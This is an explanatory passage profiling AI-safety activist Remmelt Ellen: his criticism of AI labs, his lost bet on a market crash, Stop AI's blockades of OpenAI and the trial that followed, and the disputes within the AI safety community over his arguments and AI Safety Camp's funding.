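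He then notes that Anthropic released models that could do things ChatGPT could not, including an early agent that operated a computer. When California considered SB 1047, a safety bill, Anthropic lobbied against the parts that would have let the state penalise companies before any harm occurred, and it gave the bill weak support only after amendments. In November 2024 it agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Ellen also accuses it of campaigning about risks that are cheap to address while playing down those that would cost it money. He concedes that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI and that none of those releases was a major advance on the state of the art.

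Much of this depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and cites Hao's reporting that Google and Chinese companies held back until ChatGPT succeeded. That is good evidence that OpenAI mattered, but weaker evidence that Amodei's group did, because Hao also gives much of the credit to Sam Altman's drive and fundraising. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, replied that the founders could easily have raised the same money elsewhere, but he admitted that investing had signalled approval of the company and that this had given him pause.

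An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 said that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee didn't have time for a detailed rebuttal, but had written down conditions for quitting and said they had not been met. Another reader thought that if people worried about AI avoided the companies, the main result would be companies full of people who weren't worried, with only a small delay to AI development. A third compared the more than $600 billion invested in AI each year with the less than $0.2 billion spent on safety, and argued that doubling safety spending was far easier than noticeably reducing AI investment.

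Even if Ellen is right about the founders, he has not shown that ordinary safety researchers do harm. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is different from building bigger models, as the founders did. Ellen tells people who joined Anthropic later that the post is probably not about their work.

### Restricting the companies from outside

Ellen wants the alliance he proposed in August 2024 to cut off what AI companies need in order to grow.

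| What the companies rely on | The harm Ellen describes | Possible allies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copying creative work and personal information without permission | Artists, writers, publishers and privacy advocates |
| Labour | Exploiting data workers and automating people's jobs | Workers and the groups that represent them |
| Uses | Selling systems for every purpose without testing them for each one | Consumer organisations and professionals who would have to rely on the systems |
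| Hardware | Polluting and using large amounts of resources | Environmentalists and people who live near data centres |

He expected evidence about data to have the quickest effect, because publishers and authors could use it in court. In 2024 he thought AI's pollution was not yet notable compared with the fossil fuel industry's. He posted a list of 15 lawsuits against OpenAI on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2024, and a map of 40 American copyright suits against AI companies there a year later. He also looked for allies on the political right, and in September 2025 drew attention to speeches against AI at a conference of American conservatives.

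Ellen suggested restricting the uses of AI through premarket approval in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024). Developers would have to design each model for uses specified in advance, and independent auditors would check the safety tests before the model went on sale. Medical devices already have to pass a similar process. Ellen thinks safety research can succeed under such limits, because a system that interacts with the world in fewer ways can fail in fewer ways.

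People can join these campaigns without accepting his claims about AGI. That makes an alliance easier to build, but also easier for companies to break up. A company could license the books it uses, pay its data workers better, buy cleaner electricity and still keep working towards AGI. Settling with its critics would also make the company look safer, by Ellen's reasoning. Premarket approval comes closer to what he wants because it would limit the systems themselves.

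### A market crash

Ellen believes the best opportunity for such restrictions would come if AI companies ran short of money. In August 2024 he estimated at least an 80% chance that, within five years, AI investment would fall sharply and the companies' share prices would crash. In *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and could lose users to cheaper models. He expected a crash to leave executives distracted and short of funds while journalists turned against them and the public grew angry. He argued that campaigners should prepare even if they thought a crash unlikely, because the only comparable opportunity he could think of was an AI system causing or nearly causing a catastrophe.

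In April 2025 he looked for someone to bet against him. The offer, made by Remmelt (2025), in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, attracted Marcus Abramovitch, a market trader and forecaster. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and that Ellen would pay $5,000 if it didn't. A crash meant that at least two of these three things had happened:

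- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

At these odds, Ellen would break even if the chance of a crash was one in six. He estimated the chance at about a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500, while Abramovitch estimated it at about 4%. Within two weeks Ellen had lowered his estimate to one in eight, for an expected loss of $1,250. He kept the bet as a hedge, planning to give any winnings to someone who could organise communities against the weakened companies.

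By early 2026 Ellen could no longer win the bet. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and, on a low estimate, another $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its thresholds for both years, so a collapse at Nvidia would not have been enough for Ellen to win. Abramovitch agreed and wrote that he had asked Ellen for payment. Neither of them said in the thread whether Ellen had paid.

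Ellen's losing the bet doesn't refute his forecast. He expected a crash by 2029, and thought investment would probably fall while customers mostly kept their subscriptions. He had wanted to measure venture capital deals, but Abramovitch preferred to avoid figures that interest rates or tariffs could affect, so they settled on revenue. A forum reader noticed the mismatch between the forecast and the measure as soon as they announced the bet.

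The revenue figures are worse for his strategy. Ellen had warned that if companies started earning billions from large models, the world would get locked into a path towards extinction. They now take in billions, though that is revenue, not profit. A crash could also cost campaigners money. Tallinn says he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, and that the amount he gives depends on his wealth.

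### What if rivals don't pause?

Without a crash or a law that binds everyone, a company that wants to stop has to consider its competitors. In March, Remmelt (2026) asked readers of *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?* to write a policy for an AI company whose chief executive accepts eight premises. The premises are that AI brings power and benefits but could become unsafe for everyone, that some developers, the "bad guys", will keep scaling it whatever happens, and that the "good guys" are trying to keep it safe. If the good guys pause, they fall behind and lose the power to make the most advanced AI safer. If they race ahead, they can build a safer version, but the bad guys learn from them and catch up sooner. The last premise is that everyone dies if anyone ever builds an AI that is unsafe enough.

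Ellen didn't offer an answer. On these premises, neither pausing nor racing is enough, because a company that pauses leaves its rivals free to build the fatal system, and one that races helps them build it sooner. Making one company's model safer doesn't save anyone if another company can still build a deadly one. The chief executive also wants a policy to lobby for, and that could be Ellen's preferred solution of outside restrictions on every company, although the premises don't cover whether governments could enforce them. Someone who favours racing would need to add the premise that the leading company could use its AI to stop the others.

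## How did he defend Stop AI, and how did the AI safety community respond?

In October 2024 Stop AI announced that its members would sit down in front of the gate of an OpenAI office in San Francisco at noon on the 21st. They expected to be arrested, and planned to return and block the gate after each release until a court held them in custody to await trial. Ellen, then an organiser of the group, posted the press release with his own comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum as *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*.

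He stressed that the blockade would be peaceful and wrote that the group refused to work with any activist who had "other plans". His co-organisers Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were the ones prepared to go to jail.

### The necessity defence

At trial the protesters would plead necessity, arguing that they had broken the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. According to the press release, winning might allow them to block AI offices and data centres to their "heart's content". Ellen, who expected less, thought a win would at least leave them free to keep blocking OpenAI until it stopped causing more and more harm. He noted that climate activists had tried the same plea with mixed results.

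The plea requires an emergency, but Ellen did not expect AGI soon, and his argument that it would cause extinction covers a period of centuries. He therefore based the plea on harm he thought OpenAI was already doing. The press release accused the company of laundering people's texts and images, using a great deal of energy, and producing disinformation and deepfakes. Such harm is easier to show in court than a future extinction, but it is much less serious, and people can fight some of it lawfully, as Ellen knew from the lawsuits he had been listing.

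### Correcting his own side

A colleague had written the press release in a hurry, and Ellen disagreed with several of its claims in front of the readers he was trying to win over.

| What the press release claimed | What Ellen wrote |
|---|---|
| AI experts put the chance that AGI will cause human extinction at 14–30%. | The range mixes two different surveys, and the people who answered the second had largely selected themselves. |
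| Some experts think AGI could arrive within the year. | This "makes no sense", because AI systems would need a lot of tinkering and learning to cope with a large and messy world. |
| A small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. | A small group can be a thorn in OpenAI's side and draw attention, but stopping AI would take many communities acting together. |
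| 63% of Americans want regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. | Most Americans probably don't feel strongly about it yet, and answering a poll takes little commitment. |

His colleague had argued that the surveys understate the risk, because researchers don't want to believe that their profession will end the world. Ellen answered that researchers could just as well be overstating it.

Ellen's correction also contained an error. He had called the 14% figure a median, but a reader pointed out that the survey's median was 5%. Ellen checked and found that 14.4% was the mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The question had also covered "severe disempowerment" of humanity as well as extinction. He thanked the reader and promised to add a note to the post.

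He let the release's 99% figure for the risk of extinction stand, because he had his own argument for it.

### What readers made of it

Some readers respected the protesters for accepting arrest. One who admired their courage urged them to "please try to win" if they were going to make such a sacrifice, and advised them to hire a better writer. But readers voted the post down to about −13 on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one LessWrong commenter was appalled that it had not done worse there.

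Most of the complaints were about the 99% figure and the style. A sympathetic reader wished Ellen would not tie Stop AI to that number, because even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they disagreed with it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader predicted that people would see the figure in bold, check what experts thought, and find that only a small fringe agreed. This reader also objected to the exclamation marks, sudden capitals and long, confusing paragraphs, and suggested testing future texts on people who knew nothing about AI safety. Ellen broadly agreed with the advice on wording and said it would help with future texts.

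A third reader doubted that expert opinion mattered so much, since Extinction Rebellion had become a large climate movement despite making claims about extinction that go beyond the science. The reader may be right about the general public. Ellen told critics that the release was meant for the public and not for them, but he had posted it on two forums where many readers work on AI risk and have opinions about the probabilities.

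Another commenter noticed a bigger gap. The case for a blockade has to show that AI won't be safe by default, that technical work alone won't fix this, and that disruptive protest helps. Ellen had spent most of his space on the danger and left readers to work out the value of blockades for themselves. He agreed, and said that he and Kirchner were too swamped to write up that argument properly. He cited the British climate group Just Stop Oil and the Children's March, a 1963 civil rights protest in Alabama, as examples of civil disobedience that had worked. When a reader asked for an estimate of cost-effectiveness, he said he preferred tactics with a track record to "fragile" calculations. But a list of successes doesn't show how often such tactics fail, which a group choosing between a blockade and lawful lobbying would want to know.

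A reader supplied part of the missing argument from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam argues that a protest can work even if most people dislike it, because it attracts the few who are willing to take risks. If the authorities ignore the protesters, the movement grows, and if they overreact, it gains sympathy and grows faster. The reader disagreed with Hallam about moderates, believing that they get the results, though within boundaries that extremists have set.

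### The charge of crankery

Thomas Kwa, who had raised the example of semiconductor factories, was harsher. He wrote that the community regarded the core arguments Ellen endorsed as crankery, and he listed what he saw as the classic signs: the argument's supporters claimed a full mathematical proof that safe AI was impossible, invoked Gödel's theorem (on the limits of formal proof) and Galois theory (a branch of algebra), and laid out their reasoning like a poem. Kwa quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had read some of the material and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

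Ellen replied that he had never claimed there was a mathematical proof. He had compared Landry's formal reasoning with Gödel's and Galois's only to help readers who knew their work. Landry broke his sentences into short lines so that people could check each part. Ellen thought Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project.

Kwa conceded that he could not verify the claim about Gödel and Galois, because the archived pages did not load properly, and that superficial signs could not prove an argument worthless. But he thought Christiano had been suitably cautious, and asked whether anyone really had to read Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics before forming an opinion. Ellen said that he and Landry had stopped using the word "proof" because it misled people.

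Ellen thought it was fine for busy researchers to say that they had no time and would rely on their usual filters for bad arguments. He objected when they called someone a crank without finding a false premise or a faulty step. That is a reasonable standard, but he did not keep to it in his own defence. He told readers that an insider's authority was not a reliable way to check an argument, yet he asked why Anders Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. He also mentioned that Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, had read the book and taken it seriously. Kwa and Ellen had both cited authorities, but they then moved on to the argument itself, which was more useful.

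### The camp's money

In January 2025 Ellen's reputation became a problem for AI Safety Camp, whose organisers were raising money for an eleventh edition. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called stopping AI "pretty reasonable and good" but said that Ellen had "gone off the deep end". He said this was the main reason he did not support the camp, and that he might otherwise have filled the funding gap himself. His best guess was that it would be slightly good if the camp closed and someone else started something similar.

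Ellen asked what he had done wrong, and wondered whether Habryka disliked his attacks on generative AI on Twitter, the intensity of his messages or his views on control. Habryka said messaging strategy was definitely not the problem. He thought Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments, reacted badly when people tried to explain what was wrong with them, and stated false things with great confidence. Ellen thought the forum tended to sideline people with unpopular ideas. Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen detailed feedback, and that a community must be allowed to reach a judgement at some point.

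Habryka also thought, without great confidence, that recent camps had got worse. He had heard of three or four conversations in which people hesitated to take part because of Ellen, and he would advise people against taking part. Linsefors doubted that Ellen's views had affected the projects. She said that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that the organisers had little to do with a project once it started.

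Lucius Bushnaq agreed with Habryka about Ellen's argument but not about the camp. He was the first in the thread to use the word "crank", though he apparently believed Habryka had already used it. When Ellen said he was disappointed, Bushnaq replied that he still liked and respected him, but that Ellen was wrong on this technical matter in the way people imagine when they hear the word. Ellen complained that Bushnaq was stating a conviction without giving an argument. Bushnaq then gave the camp $5,500 because he thought its record was very good.

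Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, the site hosting the appeal, gave $1,000, though with more doubts. Chen was confused about why other donors weren't more enthusiastic, worried that Linsefors was leaving, and disliked how talk of stopping or pausing AI divided people. If forced to choose a side, Chen might decide that "AGI sooner would be good". Ellen replied that most of the camp's projects were in technical safety, and that slowing AI down would give alignment researchers more time. The second point is a good argument for people who think alignment is possible, but Ellen mostly doesn't think it is.

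For the eleventh edition, Ellen sought $300,000, mostly for stipends, and raised $45,115. That was just above the $40,000 he needed to run 25 projects with two paid organisers, but short of the $70,000 needed to pay a third. The tenth edition had raised $65,500 on the same site. For the twelfth, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs and $180,000 to plan further ahead, and raised about $40,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $90,000 still available, so the camp may have received more than its donors gave directly.

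It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall Ellen caused. Habryka's refusal lost the camp a possible donor. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund attributed its decision not to make a main grant for the tenth edition to competition among about a hundred projects, and to tighter funding since Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the rationalist community. Applications for that edition had risen by 65%, so even if Ellen put some people off, enough others still applied. Some funders also backed the argument that Habryka found incomprehensible, giving $305,000 in grants to Ellen and Sandberg's attempt to formalize it. That was several times what the camp raised in either appeal.

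### The arrests and the trial

Stop AI carried out its plan. According to a Stop AI event notice, Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges for blocking the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024 and an entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. The protests continued while they awaited trial.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). They refused, and the police detained several of them and cut the chains. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*,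 so the blockade is unlikely to have slowed any work on AI. The defendants admitted blocking the company's business and meant to use the trial to publicise the danger of AI.

In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed it the next month. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired City College of San Francisco teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She planned to plead necessity and hoped to call Altman as a witness if the judge allowed it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

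Kaufmyn thought the danger was much more immediate than Ellen did. She had told KQED there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence.

In June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four counts: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The jurors were not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). The judge later dismissed the count of interfering with a business, which her lawyer attributed to First Amendment free-speech problems. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, ordered her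 to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and imposed fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

The verdict gave Stop AI none of the legal freedom that Ellen had hoped for, but it did bring publicity. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August and is probably the first person jailed for a protest against AI. Democracy Now! interviewed her from her cell. There was little sign in San Francisco of the growing movement that Hallam would expect to follow. About 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference before the trial, and about 20 came to the one after the sentence. Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention from the companies to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

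### Sam Kirchner

By the time of the verdict, Stop AI had also lost Kirchner, the co-founder whose willingness to go to jail Ellen had praised. On 21 November 2025 Kirchner missed a court hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day because of threats that the authorities believed he had made.

The next day Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. According to KQED, the group warned that he "might procure a weapon" to use against employees of AI companies. Stop AI expelled him but said it still cared about him. Kirchner posted that he no longer had anything to do with the group, and then disappeared. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him since then when a Gazetteer SF reporter asked about him in 2026, and Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch. No court has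 ruled on the alleged assault and threats.

Ellen, by then an adviser, wrote in December 2025 that he felt responsible for missing the danger. He had reason to, because a year earlier he had assured forum readers that Stop AI would not work with anyone who planned violence, and had named two people, including Kirchner, as proof of its commitment. Such a promise depends on the organisers noticing when someone changes, and it is hardest to keep when that person is a founder. The group's public warning shows that other members took nonviolence seriously, but it came after the alleged assault.

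PauseAI US's earlier decision to expel Kirchner looks prudent in hindsight. But peacefully blocking a door is very different from attacking someone, and Reichstadter and Kaufmyn broke the law without violence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Journalists began asking about PauseAI and Stop AI. Goldman reported that both groups condemned the violence and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member.

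Goldman also reported that the case had revealed some activity by Moreno-Gama around PauseAI. That would loosely connect him with the group that makes its volunteers promise to obey the law, but it wouldn't show that PauseAI encouraged an attack.
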